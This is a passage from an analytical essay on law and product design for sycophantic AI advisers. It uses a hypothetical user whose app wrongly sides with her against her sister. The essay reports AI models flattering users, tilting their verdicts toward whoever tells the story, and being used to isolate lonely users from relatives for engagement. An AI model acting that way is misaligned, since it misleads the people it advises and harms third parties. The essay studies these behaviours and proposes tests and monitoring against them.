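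**"Materially distorting the behaviour of a person"** requires "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The Commission borrows the idea from EU consumer law and distinguishes it from lawful persuasion. An app that leaves Lena 80% sure when the evidence supports 50% arguably impairs her judgment appreciably. She would still need to show that the app changed her decision, the same causation problem as in California. A warning label would not necessarily protect the company, because according to the recitals, people may be aware of a technique and still be unable to resist it. This seems to have been true of the participants who read warnings about sycophancy.

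The **"significant harm"** must have happened or be reasonably likely, and it can fall on "another person", so the loss to Lena's sister counts too. Under the guidelines, psychological harm counts, and the factors to consider include its severity, duration and reversibility and the vulnerability of the people affected. The harm would be significant if an assistant deepened a user's delusions or encouraged suicide, but a year's estrangement between two adults who can still make up probably falls short.

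Unintended sycophancy can therefore fall under the ban, but ordinary sycophancy usually will not. The guidelines are more lenient where a manipulative effect is incidental and the company has taken suitable steps to prevent and reduce it, which gives developers a reason to measure sycophancy. Variant B fits the word "purposefully" most easily, but the regulator would still have to prove significant harm, and a fine would not compensate Lena or her sister.

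### The new Product Liability Directive

Another EU law, a directive, partly governs compensation in Europe. EU countries must apply it to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces rules from 1985 and states that software, including AI, is a product, which had long been in doubt. Free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how the product was presented, how people could reasonably be expected to use it, and its ability to keep learning after release. A manufacturer is usually not liable for a defect that appeared only after the sale, unless the defect came from software or updates that the manufacturer still controlled. OpenAI's update of April 2025 is the kind of change this rule is meant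 to cover.

The directive also covers products that involve several companies. The deployer that sells Lena's app under its own name would count as the app's manufacturer, and the developer would count as the manufacturer of a component, the model. If a defect in the model makes the app defective, an injured person can claim the whole loss from either company, and the two companies then divide it between themselves. No company can exclude its liability to injured people through its terms of use, but a court may reduce the damages if the injured person was also at fault.

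Claimants also get help with proof. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. Lena, for example, would want to see test results on how often the model sided with people who were in the wrong. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume it once the claimant has shown that it is likely.

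Two limits would nonetheless exclude most cases of flattery from the directive. First, it covers only death, personal injury, damage to property and loss of data. Personal injury includes harm to mental health only if it is medically recognised, so depression after the break could count but sadness would not. Second, under the directive's recitals, information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, under the old rules, that a newspaper was not a defective product although its health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A company might argue that its assistant's advice is also information. The comparison is imperfect, because a newspaper prints one mistaken column, while a model produces a slanted answer for each person who asks. European courts will have to decide whether a complaint about that tendency concerns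 the software or only its words, a distinction similar to the one Judge Conway drew between an app's design and the ideas expressed in it.

### Sunstein's right against manipulation

None of the American laws discussed here prohibits manipulation in itself. Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who once ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, argues in *Manipulation* (2025) for a right not to be manipulated. He treats manipulation as a kind of trickery that fails to respect people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. As a moral right, this is broad and applies to governments as well as companies.

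Sunstein wants the legal right to be much narrower. He argues that manipulation is a broad and disputed idea, so a law against all of it would be vague and cover too much. People could not tell in advance what the law forbade, and officials could use it against advertising, political speech or ordinary charm. The law does not punish every lie or unkindness either. He would therefore start with particular practices that take people's money or time without their real consent, which he argues is a form of theft. Examples include hidden fees and subscriptions that are easy to start but tedious to cancel.

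Philosophers' disagreements about manipulation support his caution. On some accounts an honest shopkeeper manipulates her customers, and on others nobody manipulates Lena in variant A. A judge should not have to choose between these theories before fining a company. The AI Act addresses the same worry differently. It keeps the broad term and adds a demanding test of harm, which leaves companies less sure in advance what the law forbids.

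But a list of specific practices can miss new ones, and flattery does not fit the model of theft very well. In variant B the company gains Lena's subscription through trust that its advice has not earned, which comes close to Sunstein's examples, but the fee is the smallest part of what she lost. A narrow rule for this case could forbid a company to offer a service as impartial advice when its own tests show that the service takes the user's side whatever the facts. The rule would not need the word "manipulation". Lawmakers would also have to require those tests, or the developer in variant A would escape the rule by never running them.

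## What developers and deployers owe users in design

Damages and fines come after a product has already misled someone. A developer that wants to avoid misleading people needs requirements it can apply earlier, while choosing training signals and writing tests. Klenk proposes that designers treat the absence of manipulation as a product requirement. Lange argues that developers hold power over users much as a trustee does over a beneficiary, and therefore owe them similar duties.

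### Designing against manipulation

Klenk proposes that engineers design for non-manipulation the way they already design for values such as safety and privacy. Designers would first decide what manipulation is, then find out how the people affected understand it, and finally write specifications, repeating these stages as they learn more. The first stage matters a great deal because different definitions of manipulation lead to different products.

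If manipulation is hidden influence, the remedy is disclosure. The team must still decide whether to disclose the result the company wants, the psychological effect of agreement, or only that a model wrote the reply. In the last case, a label saying "written by AI" would be enough, and the model could keep flattering people. Klenk objects that relying on disclosure shifts the work of resisting manipulation from the company to its victims.

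If manipulation is trickery, the team has to look for an intention to mislead. It would review the deployer's standing instructions and reject the instruction in variant C if its purpose was to make upset people falsely sure of themselves. In variant A, where the developer doesn't know about the tendency, the team would find nothing to correct.

If manipulation is indifference to whether an influence shows people their reasons, the team has to ask why the product influences people as it does. One of Klenk's examples is a health assistant that reads a user's purchases and writes, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal." On this account, it matters whether the designers chose shame because it helps the user see a reason to eat differently or only because it changes what people order. For Lena's app, the team would have to examine the reward itself. It could ask experienced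 counsellors to reply to a few hundred accounts of quarrels, aiming only to help each person see their reasons, and then count how often the preference model scores a flattering reply above the counsellor's. If the count was high, the team would know before any training that the reward favours flattery.

The indifference account is the best of the three for design because it is the only one that gives the team something to fix in variant A. Its breadth is a drawback when accusing someone, since it also covers honest shopkeepers, but a design team just has more to check.

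Klenk also gives reasons to distrust two shortcuts. A filter for manipulative wording will often fail, because a sentence such as "you promised to give it to me!" can be a guilt trip or a fair reminder. Asking raters to mark down manipulative answers is not much more reliable, because people are often poor at recognising manipulation. A developer that relied on raters to remove flattery would depend on the same judgment that allowed it.

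### Lange's argument from trust

A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee or a lawyer, who has undertaken to act in another person's interest and has discretion over matters important to that person. The law holds fiduciaries to a higher standard than ordinary sellers. Lange's argument that developers belong in this category has four premises:

1. **Discretion.** Developers continually make choices, about training, memory and personality for example, that affect users' judgment, mental health and time.
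2. **Vulnerability.** Users can't inspect the training data or the test results, and nothing they can do, including leaving, protects them from harmful choices that the developer makes for reasons unrelated to their welfare.
3. **Reliance.** People who use an assistant for months confide in it, adapt it to themselves and come to depend on the developer's good judgment.
4. **Undertaking.** By designing an assistant to seem attentive and concerned for the user, the developer undertakes to act in the user's interest.

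The first two premises clearly hold for the developer of Lena's model. As Lange says, they are not enough, because employers also have discretion over vulnerable people without being their fiduciaries. The third premise is doubtful if Lena asked the app only one question. Lange's tests are what a system is for, how much it invites people to disclose, and how long they are meant to use it. An app for sensitive advice meets the first test and perhaps the second, but one conversation doesn't meet the third. In that case, Lena's claim to an honest attempt at advice is better supported by what the app offered her. A general-purpose assistant that someone uses for months meets all three tests.

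The fourth premise is the most disputable, since no developer signs a promise to put users first. Lange replies that the law recognises undertakings people make through conduct, even where a contract denies them. Attentiveness alone isn't enough, since nobody thinks an attentive car salesman is the buyer's trustee. But he sells one car, which the buyer can have a mechanic check, whereas an assistant invites people to rely on its judgment repeatedly about matters they can't easily check. Another objection is that reliance has to be reasonable, and may become less so as people learn how companies profit from their attention. But a surgeon who recommends a needless operation still betrays the patient, even though patients know that surgeons earn money from operations.

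If users have a claim to loyalty from the owner of a chatbot designed to seem devoted to them, that claim fills a gap in the view that manipulation wrongs people only by infringing some other right. Lonely users of a free chatbot that promised them only company had no claim to good advice. But the owner would still infringe their claim to loyalty by using the chatbot to turn them against their relatives so that they keep talking to it.

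The fiduciary argument protects Lena's sister less, because fiduciaries owe their duties to the people who rely on them. A lawyer's loyalty to a client, for example, can harm the other side. The companies' duty to the sister has to come from the ordinary duty not to harm people carelessly. In practice the two duties rarely conflict here, because Lena can't judge the quarrel well without considering her sister's side.

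### Four duties and a conflict of interest

From these premises Lange derives four duties, which apply to Lena's case as follows:

- **Loyalty** requires the developer not to put its own interests ahead of the user's. The developer in variant B breaches it by keeping the flattery because it brings people back.
- **Care** requires competent judgment, and also requires the developer to find out what it needs to know. The developer in variant A breaches it by never testing for a well-known problem.
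- **Good faith** requires the developer to use its authority only for purposes that fit the relationship. It would breach this duty if it turned an adviser that people had come to trust into a sales assistant.
- **Candour** requires the developer to tell users what they need to know to protect themselves. A deployer that takes on such duties breaches this one in variant C by keeping its instruction secret.

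A breach of loyalty need not harm anyone. Lange compares the developer to a trustee who invests trust money in a business she profits from. She breaches her duty even if the investment does well, because the beneficiary was entitled to a decision made for his benefit and cannot check each decision for bias. Similarly, even if Lena's sister had been cruel for years and the break was good for Lena, the developer in variant B would still have shaped the advice she received to serve its own interests.

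This duty is better understood as forbidding companies to let their own interest decide what advice people get. Lange allows companies to make a profit and to consider it in their decisions. A stricter reading could put every commercial developer in permanent breach, since they all want people to come back.

Fiduciary law deals with such conflicts in three steps, which Lange applies to assistants. A fiduciary must eliminate a conflict if she can. If she can't, she must neutralise it so it doesn't affect her judgment. If neither is possible, she must stop the activity.

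To eliminate the conflict completely, a developer would need to have no financial interest in whether people return. Even a flat monthly subscription doesn't achieve this. Lange proposes neutralising the conflict by separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who design the assistant's behaviour, having outsiders review the training, recording the reasons for decisions, and making named people answerable for them. Lange doubts this will be enough. A financial adviser's commission is separate from the advice she gives, but when a developer trains an assistant on engagement, the company's interest becomes the target that shapes every answer.

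That is a good reason to apply the third step to the training signal. A developer can stop rewarding engagement in an advice service without closing it, though people will probably use it less. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reports that OpenAI made ChatGPT less sycophantic in 2025 and that people then used it less. Accepting such a loss is better evidence of a company's loyalty to users than publishing principles.

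### Khan and Pozen's objections

Lange builds on a 2016 proposal by the law professor Jack Balkin, who argued that companies holding large amounts of personal data should count as "information fiduciaries", with duties to the people the data is about. Lange summarises three of the objections that the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen raised in 2019: that the conflict of interest is built into these companies' structure, that nobody could enforce such duties at the scale of a large platform, and that calling companies fiduciaries might pre-empt stronger measures.

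Lange replies by narrowing the claim to assistants that people rely on over time, rather than every digital platform. Lange calls for changes inside companies that do not depend on individual users suing them, and offers the proposal as a supplement to regulation and competition law.

The reply is strongest on the first objection. Lange agrees that the conflict is structural, and the rule that a conflicted activity must stop is a serious constraint on a company that can't separate its income from its advice. The reply leaves most of the enforcement objection unanswered, because a company that reorganises its own departments may do it badly or only for show. Lange acknowledges the risk that developers will adopt a few measures, declare themselves compliant and leave the conflict in place. Whether the fiduciary label delays tougher laws depends more on legislators than on Lange's intentions.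 Outside checks with the power to publish their findings would reduce both dangers.

### Where the two approaches meet

Although Klenk begins with the influence and Lange with the relationship, both would fault a developer that doesn't care whether its system's answers help, even if no particular user comes to harm. Neither thinks a general warning is enough, and both want developers to keep monitoring a system after release. Klenk cites an early Microsoft chatbot that worked well at first and went wrong as it adapted to what users told it.

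The table turns these shared demands into six choices.

| Choice | Who controls it | What could show that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Signals rewarded in training | Developer | The preference model stops scoring flattery above counsellors' replies |
| Tests before release | Developer for the model, deployer for the finished app | The company delays a release when the results are bad |
| Monitoring across users | Whoever holds the conversations | Outside reviewers confirm that it finds problems and corrects them |
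| Default behaviour | Developer first, then deployer through its instructions | The verdict on a quarrel doesn't depend on who tells the story |
| Disclosure | Developer to deployers, deployer to users | Readers change how sure they are, and not only what they think of the app |
| Children and people in crisis | Both | Clinicians approve of the replies in long test conversations |

### Choosing what to reward

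According to Lange, rewarding evidence that users benefited creates no conflict. Relying on satisfaction is at first a question of competence, because satisfaction is an imperfect sign of benefit. It becomes disloyal if the developer knows where the sign misleads and leaves it uncorrected to protect engagement. Lange considers rewarding retention or income a conflict from the start.

A developer may use thumbs-up clicks if it checks them against better evidence. For personal advice, it could follow up with a few thousand willing users after six months, or have counsellors grade a sample of answers. Where the clicks disagree with this evidence, it should give them little or no weight. The weight can also differ by subject, since a click on a recipe is more trustworthy than a click on a judgment about a family member.

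The people who choose the training signals also need incentives to choose well. *AI Sycophancy*, a set of questions about chatbot companies from Georgetown Law, asks whether the executives responsible for sycophancy earn more when users send more messages each day, whether staff performance targets take sycophancy into account, and who authorises a release. The answers would reveal more about a company's loyalty to its users than a mission statement would, and a regulator or a large deployer could demand them.

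### Testing a quarrel from both sides

When a user asks for advice about a quarrel, developers can test the model for flattery without knowing who was right, which people often dispute. They can describe the same quarrel in two separate conversations, once as each person would tell it. If the model tells both people that they were right to blame the other, at least one of those verdicts is wrong.

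If one person in each quarrel is right and the other wrong, and the model's two replies are otherwise independent, the rates from the earlier calculation give very different results on this test. The impartial adviser, who agrees with 80% of people in the right and 20% of people in the wrong, would endorse both sides in 16% of quarrels. The more realistic app, with rates of 95% and 51%, would do so in about 48%, and a model that agrees with 86% of people regardless of who is right would do so in about 74%. A tester could easily tell these three apart with 100 quarrels, or 200 short conversations.

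A model could pass a test for sycophancy by never telling users they are right, which would be useless to a person whose partner hits her. The developer should therefore also include cases in which the user clearly deserves support, and report both results. The test should include long conversations too, since a model may raise doubts at first and give way when the user insists.

The deployer has to run the same test on its finished app, because its standing instructions, even an innocent one to be warm, can change the result. It should use the kinds of questions its customers ask, and repeat the test whenever the developer updates the underlying model. It should also ask the developer for the developer's test results and for notice of changes. A small company could do most of this in a few days.

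### Watching for what single conversations hide

A company that holds millions of conversations can see a pattern that Lena cannot see from her own. Lange therefore claims that the duty of care includes an obligation to know. A developer that could detect a harmful trend but does not look is in breach, even if it could not have prevented the harm. Lange accepts that the law requires only reasonable inquiry, but doesn't want companies to decide alone what is reasonable. If a company claims that monitoring would cost too much, independent reviewers should be able to examine that claim and publish their findings.

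Anthropic has published an example of such monitoring, a study of conversations in which people asked its model, Claude, for personal guidance (quoted in Willison, 2026). An automatic classifier found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The average alone would have hidden the problem in conversations like Lena's. The classifier checked, among other things, whether Claude was willing to push back and whether its praise was in proportion to merit. It could not determine who had been right in a quarrel, so it might have missed a calm, confident verdict for the wrong side.

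Averages can hide even more when a model has learned to flatter only the few users who reward it. If they make up 2% of users, a sample of 10,000 conversations will contain about 200 of theirs, which is enough to measure the problem if the developer examines them separately. The developer therefore has to compare users by how they write and what they seem to want, as well as by subject.

### Defaults and disclosure

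Most people never change a setting, so the default determines what they get. For a question like Lena's, a good default would acknowledge that she was hurt, point out that the app has heard only one side, and ask what her sister said when she apologised. It could then give an opinion. A user who wants only support can ask for it, as in variant D, and the app can provide it without adding a verdict.

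Candour applies to the assistant's answers as well as to its label. Lange argues that a warning at sign-up fails because people forget it or assume that the current conversation is an exception. An adviser who warns clients once that he flatters people, and then flatters them daily, is not being candid. A deployer should still publish how its app performed when it was given both sides of a quarrel, and put a short summary next to any verdict. It should then test whether this changes readers' confidence, because warnings have so far changed people's opinion of the assistant more than its effect on them.

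Companies also owe users notice when they change a system in ways that matter. Lange cites research on an app whose users felt closer to their AI companion than to their closest human friend. After an unannounced update changed the companion's behaviour, the share of posts about mental health in the app's user community rose roughly fivefold. A company that suddenly removes flattery from a companion may therefore hurt the people it is trying to protect. It should explain the change beforehand and give them time to adjust.

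### Children and people in crisis

A company can't rely on a nine-year-old's consent, and a child's enthusiasm is poor evidence that an assistant is helping. Developers should therefore keep children's clicks and time spent out of the reward. This requires estimating users' ages, which is easier for a deployer that makes an app for schools than for the developer of a general model. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17, on the grounds that their developmental needs differ from those of adults. A deployer whose app attracts younger children would need stricter rules of its own.

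An assistant should take the feelings of someone in crisis seriously without endorsing every conclusion the person draws from them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for model behaviour, calls for empathy and crisis resources and warns against unrealistic reassurance. The October 2025 version also kept the instruction never to "change or quit the conversation", which the Raines criticise in their lawsuit. Ending the conversation may abandon someone, but an assistant that always continues can become the only one they talk to. Tests with long conversations, graded by clinicians, could help to decide when the assistant should bring in a person. The deployer has to make that person available, because the assistant can't hand a user over otherwise.

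### What companies can fairly ask of users

It is fair to ask users for things that take little effort and no technical knowledge. Lena could include her sister's side in her message, ask the app for the best case against her, and talk to one other person before doing something hard to reverse. The more a decision affects somebody else, the more of this she should do. Users who know that their clicks train the model should also avoid rewarding answers they recognise as flattery.

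It is unfair to expect users to monitor the product for flattery. In interviews by Shi and colleagues, people often missed flattery or took it for normal politeness, especially when they were concentrating on a task or doubted their own judgment. Some recognised it but liked it anyway because it was comforting. A rule that users must be vigilant would demand most from people who are upset or unsure of themselves. The app can do some of this checking for users by asking those who describe a conflict how the other person would tell the story. If users seldom answer, the company should improve the question rather than blame them.

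### What OpenAI and Anthropic now promise

Both companies have published rules against sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec tells the model not to change its position just to agree with the user, and rules out even white lies. But users and deployers (whom OpenAI calls "developers") can override this default with an explicit instruction. A stricter rule, which nobody outside OpenAI can override, forbids relationships that undermine a user's capacity or desire for human ties. In one example, a user is considering giving up on all her friends, and OpenAI approves a reply suggesting that she tell them how she feels.

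In variant C, these rules would let the deployer order the model to take Lena's side, but perhaps not to encourage her to cut off her sister. It is unclear whether one bad answer counts as the kind of "relationship" OpenAI means. OpenAI also tells the model not to mislead users by quietly following a deployer's instructions, but makes an exception for instructions marked as confidential. A deployer could use that exception to hide that its app takes sides, although OpenAI warns that misleading people may violate its separate usage policies.

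A better rule would let users, but not deployers, waive the user's protection against flattery, because that protection exists for the user's sake. Deployers' instructions currently outrank users' wherever the two conflict, which makes such a rule awkward. OpenAI has promised more for its own products. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) states that the company will never use its standing instructions to compromise the model's objectivity on purpose. That promise wouldn't protect Lena, who used another company's app.

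OpenAI's commitment on engagement has become more explicit. The October 2025 rules barred the model from pursuing revenue for OpenAI or other model providers but did not mention time spent. By March 2026, OpenAI was describing the same section as a commitment to optimise answers for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". "Non-beneficial" leaves room for judgment, so how much the commitment protects users will depend largely on who measures benefit.

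In its counterpart, *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic asks its model to avoid sycophancy and to avoid encouraging engagement or reliance that isn't in the person's genuine interest. This comes close to Lange's duty of loyalty, but Lange imposes the duty on the company, which chooses the rewards, rather than on the model.

Neither document proves how a model behaves. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow such rules, points out that OpenAI's April 2025 update broke the company's own rule on sycophancy. OpenAI calls its rules a target, and Anthropic warns that Claude may fall short and promises to report the gaps. Tests provide better evidence. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents scenarios that measure how well OpenAI's models follow the rules, and OpenAI reports broad improvement over time. The scenarios cover many rules with a few examples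 each, so they could easily miss flattery that appears only with certain users. OpenAI runs separate tests for sycophancy, and those results matter more to someone in Lena's position.

### Is this paternalism?

An adult who likes agreeable answers may, with some justification, resent a company that decides she would be better off with other ones. Lange describes a developer that makes its assistant push back more often because it thinks this is good for people, even though it expects to lose business. The developer is loyal and announces the change. Lange still considers this a breach of good faith, even if the developer is right about what is good for users, because users never authorised it to reshape the assistant around its own view of how they should live.

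A developer can justifiably correct a flattering model if the change brings the service closer to what the company offered. For people who signed up for advice, correcting a bias that spoiled the advice is a repair, like recalibrating a bathroom scale that reads too low. But turning a cheerful companion into a critic imposes something its users didn't sign up for, so the company should offer them a choice.

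Honest advice also leaves the decision with the user. When someone asks whether to break up with a partner, OpenAI wants the model to reply that only they can decide and to help them think about what has changed. Lena could still have blocked her sister after a reply like that. A developer influences users even if it does nothing further, because the penalty weight and signals it has already chosen determine how often its model agrees. Amanda Askell, who leads work on Claude's character at Anthropic, describes the aim in Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026): people like others "looking out for us without being paternalistic".

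### The value of warmth

A second objection is that people need kindness, and that a company worried about flattery will produce a cold assistant. Training for warmth has made models less accurate, so developers might be tempted to remove the warmth. That would be a loss, because someone who feels attacked stops listening, and a kind reply may be the best part of a lonely person's day.

An assistant can be warm without agreeing with the user. Axios quotes Askell as saying that telling people something hard to hear, without harshness, is a way of showing care for them. The app could have told Lena that a quarrel with someone she loved must have been painful, and then asked about the apologies. OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its example of a user who feels lonely. It approves of an offer to listen, but not of a reply in which the assistant wishes it could hold the user and calls them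 special.

Developers don't yet know how far they can train a model to be warm without making it less accurate. They could reward replies that are both kind and frank, then use the two-sided test to compare the resulting model with one trained only to be kind. If warmth and accuracy still conflict, developers should choose between them according to the purpose of the service. They can accept slightly less accuracy in a companion for idle conversation, but in an adviser on family quarrels they should give up some warmth first.

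### Monitoring and privacy

A company has to watch users more closely to notice harm that they can't see, and Lange admits that this gives the company more power over them. People tell assistants things they haven't told their families. A company that analyzes users to find and protect the lonely ones could use the same analysis to sell them something. Lena's message also describes her sister, who never agreed to let any company read about her.

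Companies can reduce the intrusion. A classifier can count sycophantic replies without any employee reading them, and the company can keep the totals and delete the rest. The company can also ask volunteers to share conversations, and bar staff who work on engagement and advertising from using the results. Some risk remains because someone has to check the classifier against real conversations, and volunteers may differ from other users.

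A company might instead choose a system in which it can't see conversations. Lange thinks this is legitimate if the reason is privacy, but an evasion of duty if the reason is to avoid learning about harm. Reasons are hard to verify, and a company can easily have both, so its other conduct is a better test. The tests that use two-sided quarrels, counsellors' replies and long simulated conversations need no user data. If a company has run none of them, it is using privacy as an excuse, but if it has run them and published the results, it can credibly say that it stops there out of respect for privacy.
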